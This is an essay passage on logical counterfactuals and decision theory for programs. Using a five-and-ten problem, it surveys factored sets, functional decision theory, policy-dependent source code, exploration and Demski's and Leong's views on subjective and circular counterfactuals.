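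To avoid these loops, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) separates the guess about your move from the move itself. The guess comes before my move, and your move comes after mine. Pearl's methods have trouble with this because they start from a ready-made list of variables and work badly when some variables are functions of others. A rough model of an outcome is a function of the full outcome, and U's payment is a function of A's output. Garrabrant therefore starts from a plain set of possibilities.

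A question about the possibilities divides them into groups, one for each answer. Garrabrant calls this division a partition. A *factorization* is a set of questions, called factors, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One question comes *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.

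The set of two-bit strings has four members, 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can ask what a string's first bit is, what its second bit is, and whether the two match. The answers to any two of these questions determine the string, so any two of the questions form a factorization of the set. The only other factorization is the single question "which string is it?"

| Factors | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| First bit, second bit | Both bits come before the match |
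| First bit, match | The first bit and the match come before the second bit |
| Second bit, match | The second bit and the match come before the first bit |
| Which string it is | All three questions have the same history |

The strings are the same in every row, so the order comes entirely from the factorization. Sometimes probabilities show which row is right. Suppose someone sends a bit along a noisy wire. The bit is 1 in 20% of cases, and the wire flips 0s and 1s alike in 10% of cases. Writing the sent bit first, we get 00 in 72% of cases, 01 in 8%, 10 in 2% and 11 in 18%.

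Someone who has these four numbers but doesn't know which bit was sent can calculate that the bits match 90% of the time when the first bit is 0 (72 out of 80) and also when it is 1 (18 out of 20). They match 97% of the time when the second bit is 0 (72 out of 74), but 69% when it is 1 (18 out of 26). Whether the bits match is therefore independent of the first bit but not of the second.

Garrabrant proves that the first bit must then come strictly before the second, if we take the independence as a sign that the first bit and the match have no factor in common:

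1. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history belongs to the history of the second bit or of the match.
2. The first bit shares no factor with the match, so its whole history lies within the history of the second bit.
3. By the same argument, the whole history of the match lies within the history of the second bit.
4. The match can turn out either way, so it has at least one factor, and the first bit doesn't have that factor. The second bit's history is therefore larger than the first bit's.

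She has worked out the direction of the wire without using a clock. The noise in the wire plays the same role as the hidden digits in Ebtekar and Hutter's world, because it is independent of the wire's input but not of its output.

A factorization also provides counterfactuals. To suppose that one factor were different, one changes its value and leaves the other factors alone. If the factors are the first bit and whether the two bits match, then supposing a different first bit for the string 11 gives 00. Supposing a different second bit gives no single result, because either factor could have been different. Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others seem badly defined.

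### When only one possibility is consistent

The first bit can stand for A's output and the second for U's payment, each either 5 or 10. The match is then whether U pays what A returns. What a factorization can show about the order of the output and the payment depends on which combinations we count as possible.

| Combinations counted as possible | Ways to factor them | Order of A's output and U's payment |
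|---|---|---|
| Only the true one, in which both are 10 | One, with no factors | None, since both histories are empty |
| The two that agree with U's code | One, with a single factor | Neither comes first |
| All four | Four | Depends on the factorization |

If we admit only possibilities consistent with both programs, only one remains. Every question about it has only one answer, so every history is empty. Any two questions then come "before" each other, and neither comes strictly before the other. If we account for U's code but not A's, two possibilities remain. A's output and U's payment divide them in the same way, so they count as the same question.

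An order appears only when we admit combinations that are inconsistent with U's code, and then we have to choose a factorization. If the factors are A's output and the match, A's output comes before the payment. Supposing that A returned 5 then changes A's output but keeps U's rule, so U pays 5. If the factors are A's output and U's payment, the same supposition leaves the payment at 10, which gives the impossible world that was closest to the actual one by a naive count of differences. A needs the first factorization, which is easy to write down, but choosing it means already deciding that U's rule stays fixed.

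A reasoner who is still uncertain might get the factorization from her probabilities. Suppose she thinks A probably returns 5, with a 20% chance of 10. She has only glanced at U, so she is 90% confident that it pays what A returns, whichever number that is. Her probabilities are the same as for the noisy wire, so she will infer that A's output comes before U's payment. When she reads U's code carefully, her probability of a mismatch drops to zero and the evidence for the order disappears, although reading the code should have made her more certain that the payment depends on A.

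Garrabrant had hoped to find logical causes in a similar way, by applying Pearl's methods to the probabilities of a logical inductor. He now thinks the attempt was bound to fail because so many logical facts determine each other. He considers factored sets more promising but "still far from ready." One obstacle arises when four possibilities are equally likely. For example, a reasoner might ask of two distant digits of π that nobody has computed whether the first is odd, whether the second is odd, and whether both have the same parity. With no better information, the reasoner will find any two of these questions independent. By the argument about the wire, each question would then come strictly before each of the others, which is impossible. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common in logical induction.

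In the physical case, the order that factored sets describe can be a fact about the world. The wire flips 10% of the bits, and anyone who collects enough of them will find the same asymmetry. In the logical case, the order depends on a reasoner's uncertainty or on her choice of factors. Garrabrant mostly treats orthogonality as a property of the world, but he also suggests treating it as a simplifying assumption that an agent makes to reach a decision. For example, someone who sees that a coin has landed heads might assume that her decision doesn't affect the worlds in which it landed tails, even if this is only approximately true.

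This reading is close to Ismael's account of Pearl's models, in which someone has to choose which variables are free to vary from outside. Price's deliberator can supply one of A's two factors. A is deciding what to return, so it treats its own output as free, just as B treats B's output as free. Being the decider doesn't supply the other factor, though, because A could equally keep the payment fixed and let U's rule fail. A has to look at U's code to learn that it should keep the rule fixed and let the payment change.

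## Replacing physical intervention

A can tell from U's code which rule to keep fixed, but it still needs a way to suppose a different output. The fourth condition on the checklist requires a way of varying an act that breaks misleading correlations, which interventions provide in the physical case.

### What an intervention adds to a free choice

A free choice can mislead, as with the experimenter who induces cravings only in people from Berlin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose needle falls when air pressure is low. Low pressure also brings storms, so an experimenter who sets the needle to match the air pressure will find that it still predicts storms. A free act can also produce the effect through something other than the supposed cause. For example, patients who take a useless drug may recover more often because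 of a placebo effect.

Judea Pearl and James Woodward therefore require a "surgical" change to a variable, one that is independent of the effect's other causes and can alter the effect only through that variable. This idealises free choice, because it keeps what makes a good experimenter's choice informative but doesn't require anyone to choose. Pearl represents it with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose that the needle falls, he deletes the arrow from the air pressure to the needle, sets the needle to "low", and recalculates only the needle's effects. Storms aren't among them, so their probability stays the same.

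A's output is harder to separate from what determines it, because it follows logically from A's code. Deleting the arrow that leads to the output would mean deleting a step from a proof.

### Changing the output wherever it occurs

Functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts this. An agent that follows it imagines that its decision function has a different output, changes everything that depends on that output, and keeps the rest fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this relation "subjunctive dependence" and counts causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator shows, her note depends causally on the calculator. A calculator in Tokyo working on the same sum has no causal influence on hers, but both depend on the sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo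 would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true. It could say, for instance, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define one. Their theory instead requires a graph of what depends on what, including logical facts, and applies Pearl's method to it. The agent chooses the output *a* that maximises

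E[V | do(F = a)],

where F is the output of the agent's decision function, V is the value of the result, and "do" stands for Pearl's operation.

The graph for A and U needs one arrow, from the output of A's code to U's payment. Setting the output to 5 gives a payment of $5, and setting it to 10 gives $10, so A returns 10. A doesn't search for proofs about its own output, so it never finds the misleading one.

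*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. For two agents with the same source code, the paper distinguishes two ways to intervene on one agent's rule. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code for that agent only, while a logical intervention changes how the code compiles in every case, so both agents change.

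Suppose A runs on a laptop and U runs on a server, where U uses its own copy of A to compute the payment.

| Intervention | Laptop shows | U's copy of A returns | U pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $10 |
| Physical, on the laptop | 5 | 10 | $10 |
| Logical, on A's output | 5 | 5 | $5 |

An engineer could carry out the physical intervention, and the result would be consistent. But it would suggest to A that A's output makes no difference to its pay. The logical intervention answers A's question, but nobody can perform it.

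This makes it hard to learn what a logical intervention would do. Under other decision theories, MacDermott and colleagues say, an agent that treats its action as evidence can learn from watching similar agents, and an agent that wants to know the physical effects of its action can use a trial in which an experimenter randomly assigns actions to similar agents. For logical interventions, they can't say how an agent could find out what it needs to know, even in principle. They think it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

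Critics make the related complaint that an agency theory of causation is circular, because acting is itself a kind of causing. Price replies that he wants to explain how people came to use causal concepts, not to define causation. The theorist may describe what people do in causal terms, as long as the people don't need those terms to get started. This reply doesn't help functional decision theory, because the graph is one of the inputs to the agent's algorithm. The agent needs to know what depends on its output before it can make its first choice.

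### Which other facts change

A and U are an easy case because U runs A's exact code. It is less clear how much should change when another program is only similar to A. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and that this control drops off sharply as the correlation weakens. They ask how this would work but have no answer.

The result of an intervention also depends on where in A's run we make it. Suppose the run ends by comparing $5 with $10 and returning the larger. Replace U with a world that simulates A only as far as the comparison and then pays the amount that came out larger. This world doesn't use A's output, though it predicts it perfectly. If we set A's output to 5 by making a change *after* the comparison, $10 still comes out larger, so the world pays $10 regardless of what A returns. If we make the change *before*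 the comparison, the world pays the amount A returns.

Pearl's method gives no way to choose between these, because it starts from a graph in which someone has already chosen where to cut. Yudkowsky and Soares require everything that subjunctively depends on the output to change, and nothing else. They would want the prediction to change, but they give no general test for whether something depends on the output.

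They regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They argue that an agent only has to evaluate questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, not every impossible supposition. People seem to handle these questions fairly well, since they can notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account. Most people would probably say that the world that stops at the comparison should pay what A returns, because it is predicting A. That is some evidence that a usable rule exists, but someone would have to write it down before a program could use it.

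### Supposing that the agent had different code

Yudkowsky and Soares also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it made its decisions with a different function, to avoid impossible suppositions. For A, this might mean imagining a program that contains only "return 5" in A's place, which nothing in arithmetic rules out. But U's server would still hold A's code, so U would still pay $10. To get the right answer, the agent has to suppose that everything that copies or predicts A behaves as if A's code returned 5. They rejected the variant because this brings back the impossible supposition.

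Jessica Taylor starts from a similar idea but extends the difference to the agent's code. In her proposal, policy-dependent source code, supposing that an agent acted differently means supposing that it had different code. She describes a robot that reads its own code, acts, and later wonders what would have happened if it had acted differently. The robot imagines reading the same code and then doing something else, which is impossible because the code determines its whole policy, meaning which action it takes after each possible series of observations. With a different policy, the robot would have had and read different code. Taylor concludes that the robot set up its question wrongly and that answering it doesn't require an impossible world.

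Taylor's proposal requires that what the robot reads about its own code depend on what it will do after reading it. People normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it did earlier.

A can still safely prove the theorem "A returns 10". The supposition "I return 5" now means that the agent's code isn't A, which doesn't contradict arithmetic. A proof of what A returns therefore doesn't stop the agent from working out what returning 5 would earn, and Taylor thinks the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

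The supposition also changes U. Taylor accepts that it has consequences backwards in time, because if the agent's code were different, its programmers would have written something different. If the same programmers copied their program into U, U would contain the new program too and would pay $5. How two programs came to match would therefore matter. *Functional Decision Theory* imagines calculators on different sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If aliens had independently written A's exact code, supposing that the human programmers wrote something else would presumably leave the alien program unchanged, whereas functional decision theory would change the output of both programs.

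### How different the other worlds would be

Demski asks how far back the differences between the imagined worlds and ours go. Taylor answers that they would trace back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, or to different facts about which agent one is. Demski worries that the imagined worlds might then be very unlike ours. He considers an agent that has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, choosing between left and right. Left has always paid $10, so the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such code mostly exists in worlds where this kind of problem is extremely rare and going right is likely to pay $100. The agent would then go right and get $5.

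Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals have a worse version of the same problem. Suppose that an agent built to get the most money goes right when left obviously pays more. Either going right earns the most after all, or the agent was pursuing some other goal, or it wasn't consistently pursuing any goal. A logical counterfactual keeps the agent's code fixed, which implies that going right earns the most. Taylor finds this the hardest of the three explanations to imagine. She thinks an agent that decides to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that it isn't a pure optimiser.

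Demski worries about what else would be different if the agent were a different kind of program. He imagines programs with a built-in exception that makes them go right if at least N turns have passed and at most 1/N of them went right. Suppose that the worlds that produce such odd programs vary widely, and that one in ten is far better than ours. By around N = 10, there will be a program of this kind in a very attractive world. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to 10%, that program would go right, so the agent associates going right with the attractive world. It goes right about once in every ten turns and never learns to stop. At $10 for left and $5 for right, it earns $95 every ten turns instead of the $100 it could have earned by always going left. Demski admits that he is playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

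Taylor grants that the imagined worlds could be strange in a problematic way, since an agent with complicated goals probably came from a different process than an agent with simple ones. She expects her proposal to share a lot with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Both treat the kind of agent something is as a consequence of what it does. Demski later found the proposal more plausible but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given.

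Demski's argument seems stronger than Taylor's. Taylor may be right that different code is the most likely explanation of a right turn, but the agent needs to know what reward it would get by going right in the world it is in, not why it would go right. In Demski's example, the way an agent came to be built is correlated with the rewards in its world, much as the barometer's needle is correlated with storms, and an intervention is supposed to break such correlations. One could break this one by supposing that someone swapped the agent's code at the last moment, in a world otherwise like ours. But the swap would also have to cover U's copy of A and everything that predicts A, and Yudkowsky and Soares rejected their own variant because of that requirement.

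Taylor also agrees with a commenter that her proposal doesn't determine which other code the agent would have had. Often this doesn't matter, as when every program that returns 5 to U earns $5. Another commenter suggested using code that is exactly like the agent's own except that it acts differently in this one situation, and Taylor accepts this as one version of her proposal. This version gives a definite answer, but a world that reads the agent's code could react to the inserted exception, and Taylor notes that a decision problem could be designed to give lower payoffs for such changes. She doesn't claim to have a finished theory, but she prefers the approach because the worlds it describes are at least consistent.

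### Trying the other output

Exploration, the nearest thing to an experiment on oneself, means occasionally taking a random action to learn what it leads to. Price says the "experience" of agency he and Menzies had in mind was like the teaching experience a job advertisement asks for, which people get by teaching rather than by watching others teach. A program gets this kind of experience by exploring.

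Exploration only helps if the situation repeats, as when a program chooses between $5 and $10 every day. The program in the earlier example always took the $5 and assigned a 90% probability to the $10 being worth nothing. Traders in the market that sets its probabilities had little incentive to correct this, because the program almost never took the $10. If the program instead takes the $10 at random on 1% of days, a share in "it takes the $10 today" should cost about 1 cent, and the mistaken 90% would price a share in "it takes the $10 today and gets nothing" at 0.9 cents. A trader who sells the second share every day never has to pay out and makes $9 in 1,000 days. Those profits would grow without limit if the price stayed the same, so the market has to correct it, and the program learns to take the $10. After that, exploring means taking the $5 on 1% of days, which costs the program 5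 cents a day on average.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploring days as a separate case and believe that taking the $10 yields $10 on those days and nothing on any other. They suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. This rule resembles the chicken rule but uses a high probability instead of a proof, and it too can make an agent do something it has good reason to avoid.

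An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an exploring agent, in a world of exploring agents, that is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Stealing once at random might turn out very well for the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy.

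This can cost money in U3, a variant of U that pays whatever A returns, plus $20 if A's code shows that A returns 5 on ordinary days.

| What A returns on ordinary days | Pay on an ordinary day | Pay on an exploring day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25 | $30 |
| 10 | $10 | $5 |

If A ordinarily returns 5, exploring suggests that returning 10 would pay $5 more. If A then makes 10 its ordinary output, its pay falls to $10, and exploring suggests that going back to 5 would cost another $5. The exploring days accurately show A the effect of a random deviation, but to choose an ordinary output, A needs to know the effect of changing that output. A could find this out by comparing its ordinary pay before and after the switch, but then it would be learning from a change in its rule, which U3 can read.

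MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that uses this idea, in which an experimenter randomly assigns decision rules, not single actions, to agents. With U3, programs that ordinarily return 5 would earn $25 and those that ordinarily return 10 would earn $10, so the experiment would give the right answer. In their discussion of ordinary trials, MacDermott and colleagues say that the experimenter has to be outside the system, so that no predictor can foresee the assignment. A can't fully meet this condition, because any procedure it uses to vary its own behaviour is part of the code that U3 reads.

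Assigning rules also remains a physical intervention. U2 pays the output of a second program that uses the same rule as A, plus $1 if A returns 5. If an experimenter changes only A's rule, the second program doesn't change. The experiment then shows that returning 5 earns an extra dollar, but not what would happen if the shared rule had a different output.

### How the replacements compare

| | Is the supposition consistent? | Does it pick out one alternative? | Can the agent use it from its own standpoint? |
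|---|---|---|---|
| A different output for the same code | No | Only given a graph | Only if it has the graph |
| Different code | Yes | No, since many programs would do | Only if it sets aside having read its own code |
| Exploration | Yes, because the action really happens | Yes, the result that it observes | Yes, if the situation repeats |

An ordinary physical act does well on all of these. Striking a match is consistent with the laws of physics, the state of the match and the air largely determines what happens next, and the person who wants to know the result can strike one.

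The last column matters most for an agent-perspective account. Demski and Garrabrant point out that correct counterfactuals are simple to write down from outside a decision problem, largely because whoever describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where other agents could go. An engineer looking at A and U can draw the arrow between them or decide which program to put in A's place. The agent inside the problem doesn't have this view, and it can't observe how the world would respond to its other possible outputs.

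Taylor's proposal is awkward to apply from that standpoint. She wants the agent to use all the logic it has worked out but set aside its observations, including the observation that its code is A. Demski both likes and dislikes this, because it treats uncertainty about logic very differently from uncertainty about the world. A also does roughly the opposite, since it starts from its own code and reasons about what that code will return.

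A program could combine these methods by reading a graph from the code it has and checking the graph by exploring. This works well with U, because the payment follows A's output on exploring days as well as ordinary ones. The check fails with U2 and U3, because a random deviation by A alone changes neither the second program's output nor what U3 reads in A's code. Exploration can therefore confirm the arrows from a single act to its effects, but not the disputed arrows, which lead from A's code to copies and predictors of A.

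## Accounts by agent-foundations researchers, and their relation to Price and Ismael

Agent-foundations researchers met these difficulties while working on programs like A, and some responded much as Price and Ismael did, by starting with the agent. They disagree about how much they can derive from the agent's standpoint. Jessica Taylor tries to derive all of physics from it, while Abram Demski asks only for a coherent set of beliefs.

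### Physics from the standpoint of an agent

Taylor calls her account critical and agential. It is agential because it assumes an agent that observes, thinks and acts. It is critical, in roughly Karl Popper's sense, because it treats everything else the agent believes as a refutable conjecture. To find out what a claim means, Taylor asks what an agent could do to show that it is false.

Claims about the agent's own actions do badly on this test. Suppose a woman believes, as if it were a law, that she will take the $5. She can refute this by taking the $10. If she believes instead that she will do whatever a certain function returns, and she can compute that function, she can refute this by doing something else. Taylor concludes that no known, computable function necessarily determines what an agent does.

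The woman can, however, test claims about consequences. She can test "if I take the $10, I will see a $10 bill in my hand" by taking it. Causal claims about other things work the same way. A person can refute the claim that striking a match makes it light by striking it, but only if they are able to strike it. Taylor therefore defines causes by what an agent could find out by acting.

She then moves to physics with an experiment on gravity. An agent chooses a height and drops an object from it. A camera records the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre, and prints the results. If gravity is constant, a formula gives every number on the printout for any height the agent might choose. If the formula is wrong for some height, the agent can choose that height and find out. The agent can't use this equipment to test whether gravity is constant everywhere, so it can refute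 only a limited law about objects dropped in front of this camera.

Taylor starts with the agent, defines consequences in terms of what the agent could observe, and then defines physics in terms of those consequences. Most decision theories go in the opposite direction. They start with physics, use it to work out the consequences of actions, and then describe an agent as something that chooses actions by their consequences.

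The agent may also believe that it runs on a particular computer, and it can't refute this belief by trying to outrun its own simulation. A could likewise believe that it runs both on a laptop and on the server where U keeps its copy. It would then expect the server's copy to return 5 if it chose 5, which agrees with functional decision theory. But A adopts only one policy on a given occasion. If it returns 10, its observations also fit the hypothesis that the server holds an unrelated program whose code is "return 10".

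Chris Leong objects to Taylor's first step. Suppose someone thinks that a closed box contains a pear when it contains an apple. She would see an apple if she looked, and that counts against her belief even if she never looks. But if she believes that she will take the $5, the fact that she would see herself take the $10 if she took it doesn't count against her belief, because the belief is true as long as she takes the $5.

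Leong is correct about this, but part of Taylor's argument survives. A prediction of the woman's own choice can't constrain her the way the law of gravity does, since she could make it false. Ismael and Price similarly argued that the judgment "this is what I do" makes itself true.

Leong also thinks Taylor needs counterfactuals more than agency. People in a deterministic world can drop two weights and refute the theory that heavier things fall faster. To call a theory falsifiable before anyone has tested it, we only have to say that a certain result would refute it if someone ran the experiment, not that anyone could have run it. Taylor replied that the two ideas seem pretty much equivalent. Even so, her account begins with an agent that can do more than one thing, and she admits that this takes a kind of free will as basic. A's difficulty was to say what its alternatives amount to, and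 her account assumes it has alternatives without explaining what they are.

Taylor contrasts her view with Gary Drescher's. In *Good and Real*, Drescher describes a "choice machine", whose every action is fixed once it starts up. We can still ask what goal it was pursuing, whether another action would have achieved that goal, and whether it would have acted differently if it had believed something else. If these questions have answers, the machine's actions can make sense as means to its ends, and Drescher thinks this is enough for the machine to make choices. Taylor calls this an outside view of agency. She rejects the claim that the machine's future is already fixed, because it would be fixed only from a standpoint that nobody inside the world occupies. She doesn't expect to disagree with Drescher about the result of any experiment.

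Drescher's questions are themselves counterfactuals about a deterministic machine, so he needs a way to answer them as much as A does. Ismael's position lies between his and Taylor's. She begins with physics, as he does, but uses it to explain the agent's standpoint, including the direction of influence. According to the editorial *Making and breaking symmetries in mind and life*, she argues that the present large-scale state of the world screens off correlations with the past, so someone who knows that state learns nothing more about the past from an act. Taylor assumes the direction that Ismael tries to derive, because her claims about consequences already place the observation *after* the action.

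### Uncertainty plus control

Taylor has also defended a view that assumes less, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so several are possible as far as it can tell. It works out what must follow if it takes each one, and chooses the action with the best guaranteed result.

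To have alternatives, an agent must regard its action as under its control as well as being uncertain about it. Halfway through its hour of computing, the program B was uncertain about both a digit of π and its own output, but it had no reason to treat the ten possible digits as options. Price's IGNUS, the mind that watches its own body without directing it, is also uncertain but lacks control.

Taylor has built a formal model of this combination in linear logic, a system in which a proof normally uses each premise exactly once. In her model, an agent has choices and also believes that these choices correspond to the output of a particular program. Leong replies that this shows an agent reasoning *as though* it had free will, which it can do without believing that it has free will. Similarly, someone who rounds every number in a calculation to make it easier doesn't believe that the numbers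 are integers. This distinction may not matter for choosing, since A has to compare two outputs and can do so whether or not it thinks that both were ever really open.

Taylor distinguishes the conditionals her nonrealism relies on from counterfactuals, using the killing of Kennedy as an example. Because Kennedy was killed, we can be sure that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. It doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* killed him, someone else *would have*. Taylor's conditionals are of the first kind. The two kinds usually agree about a choice nobody has made yet. For example, a person who says "if I take the $10, I'll have $10" could just as well say "if I took the $10, I'd have $10".

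The accounts differ when the decider already knows what she will do, as in the five-and-ten problem. Taylor accepts that her nonrealism faces this problem and probably needs a device like the chicken rule to avoid it. She came to prefer policy-dependent source code, partly because it helps someone judge another agent's choice after the fact, but has since written that it works less well than she thought.

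Nonrealism is close to Price and Ismael on the moment of choice but otherwise differs from Ismael. She thinks a structure in the world determines the answers to a decider's questions, so a decider can get them wrong. If there is no fact about what taking the $10 would have paid, it is hard to explain what was wrong with the program that took the $5.

### Rules for subjective counterfactuals

Demski agrees that counterfactuals are subjective, but wants to say which ones are irrational. He compares the problem to the invention of probability theory. People who insisted on first finding the correct probability of everything might never have discovered the axioms, such as the rule that the probability of rain and the probability of no rain add up to 1. The axioms rule out some sets of beliefs but leave a great deal up to the individual. Demski thinks researchers have looked too hard for the one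 correct way to build a logical counterfactual, and should look for rules like these axioms.

He starts with a very permissive theory. Write C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be". The main rule is

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If an agent believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and it takes the $10 and ends up with something, the belief was false. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about its own action by performing the action. But a program that always takes the $5 never tests its belief about the $10, so the rule doesn't constrain that belief.

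One remedy is to make the agent try things at random. Demski wants to avoid this, because an agent that eventually tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He prefers an agent that experiments when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Suppose a program will choose between the same two bills on 1,000 days, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the $10 is worthless and a 10% chance that it is real. Taking the $10 once costs an expected $4, since the program gives up $5 for a 10% chance of $10. If the bill turns out to be real, the program gains an extra $5 on each of the other 999 days. The expected gain on those days is about $500, so the program should try the $10. If it had only one day, or had "proved" that the $10 was worthless, it would have no reason to.

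Demski himself thinks the permissive theory allows too much. He argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. To see roughly how, suppose an agent is about to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It trusts the predictor, so *given* that it takes both, it is 99% confident that the closed box is empty. But it also thinks its choice has no effect on the box, and it gives only a 50% chance that the box would be empty if it were to take both.

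The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 99 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the closed box is empty, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the agent takes only one box. When it is time to choose, the agent thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents, so it sells it back for 60. It then takes both boxes and has lost 39 cents, whatever the closed box contains.

The agent could protect itself by becoming more confident that the closed box is empty as it leans towards taking both boxes. Its two expectations would then agree for the act it performs, as Demski asks, but not for the act it rejects.

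Demski thinks that what he calls the inferential theory is probably wrong, because of the Troll Bridge problem, which the next section describes. This simpler theory treats counterfactual reasoning as conditional reasoning, so an agent considers an action by adding "I do this" to what it knows. He was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism combines it with the subjective theory, since he thinks the two start from very different intuitions. He wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to converge as it learns about its real situation, but to remain free to differ in some situations it only imagines. He hasn't yet found rules that achieve this.

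Price (2011) uses the same comparison in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He takes up a remark by David Lewis, who wondered whether anyone but a subjectivist could understand objective chance, and recommends a similarly modest subjectivism about causes. Price and Liu apply this subjectivism to causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. People usually read the theory as describing an agent's beliefs about objective causal relations, but Price and Liu argue that this reading is optional.

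Menzies and Price would also expect counterfactual and conditional expectations to match, because an agent probability is a conditional probability as judged by the agent who is choosing. But they wanted to explain causal belief by how the agent views its own act, while Demski treats counterfactual belief as basic and only constrains it.

Constraints of this kind can make beliefs coherent without making them accurate. Someone can have perfectly coherent beliefs about the weather and be wrong every day. She can correct those beliefs by observing the weather, but an agent can correct its beliefs about counterfactuals only by observing the results of actions it performs. Even this can fail in U3, the world where the payoff depends on A's ordinary behaviour, because A's random deviations don't reveal what payoff a different ordinary output would produce. Demski's rules would stop A from holding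 beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit, but A would still need another source of information about what determines the payoff in U3.

### Counterfactuals from the inside

Leong doubts that anyone can explain counterfactuals without already using them. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* he asks why agents don't construct crazy ones, for example why he didn't expect the world to explode if he published his essay. Presumably, agents with beliefs like that would do badly. But to say this, he has to compare how agents with different beliefs would do, and these comparisons are counterfactuals too.

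Leong then asks which worlds we should imagine the agents in. Someone might decide that only two worlds are possible, this one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would reject that choice because an agent who reasoned that way would do badly in the worlds that *we* think are possible. But that person would judge agents by their own set of worlds, and would nearly always conclude that people who agreed with them made the best decisions.

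In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Leong uses the example of a student and an exam to illustrate the two ways of looking at a decision. In what he calls raw reality, whether the student passes is fixed, partly because whether the student studies is fixed. The student can do only one thing, so there is nothing to decide. Decisions appear only in augmented reality, which is the same world with counterfactuals added.

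Leong compares this to Immanuel Kant's view that people can't help interpreting the world in terms of space, time and causes. Unlike Kant, he lets evidence change the framework, as relativity changed our ideas of space and time. He accepts that the justification is circular because he thinks every justification is either circular or stops somewhere. He also admits that he had "almost no idea" how to reason well in a circle and couldn't see how to get from his view to a concrete theory.

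Leong made some progress in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), using an argument by Stephen Casper. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses causal decision theory to choose the code of an agent inside it, and who concludes that the agent should follow functional decision theory. Leong suggests that using one theory to recommend another, though it looks self-defeating, is a step towards reflective equilibrium, in which people keep adjusting their principles and judgments until the two agree. They have to start from some theory, but they may end up rejecting it.

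Several readers thought the circle was less special than Leong made it sound. One argued that prediction and counterfactual reasoning use the same mechanism, which takes an input and works out the output. It works the same way whether the input describes something that will happen or something that never did. Leong replies that a machine can manipulate symbols like this without having the concept of a counterfactual, but that we can't understand or even describe what it is doing without that concept.

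That may be true, but A only needs the mechanism. The more worrying part of Leong's thesis is that a bad circle can be as stable as a good one. The program that takes the $5 treats the $10 as worthless. If it evaluates other programs by its own counterfactuals, it will count taking the $10 as a mistake.

### Letting evolution judge

In 2022 Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on whether counterfactuals are circular. The winner was *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by a LessWrong user called tailcalled, who holds that people invented counterfactuals but not causes. On this view, it is a fact about the world that physics runs forwards from a very orderly beginning, and counterfactuals are altered versions of that process that people build to learn about it.

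On tailcalled's account, agents build counterfactuals from a particular position. Each agent draws a boundary around itself and imagines different things happening inside it. For example, tailcalled can consider drinking the tea on the table, but someone in another house who considered drinking it would be making a mistake. This is very close to Price's view, though tailcalled combines it with a realism about causes that Price would resist.

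In this account, evolution also involves alternatives, but they are real organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that reason well about causes leave more descendants. We need only the historical fact that some kinds of organism became common, and don't have to imagine what another organism would have done. tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return when we say that these kinds became common *because* of how they reason.

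The same essay sketches a proof about designed programs. It compares two programs that behave alike, except that one follows causal decision theory in more situations, and concludes that a designer should prefer the more causal program because it does better in expectation. The proof assumes that a program affects the world only through its outputs, that computing power is unlimited, and that the designer cares only about results, though tailcalled grants that none of these assumptions is realistic. The first fails, for instance, if the program's code is on a public website, where other people can read it and predict what the program will do. It also fails for A, because U contains a copy of A. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where logical counterfactuals matter, and tailcalled expects that those cases would need some variant of causal decision theory.

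One commenter objected that saying one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. This counts against the proof, which compares what two programs would earn, but not against the evolutionary story, which doesn't require anyone to make a comparison. If many programs had to play against U and spent their winnings on copies of themselves, those that return 10 would soon outnumber those that return 5. A program's confused reasoning can't change this standard, but the standard doesn't help a program that is facing U for the first time and has to work out an answer.

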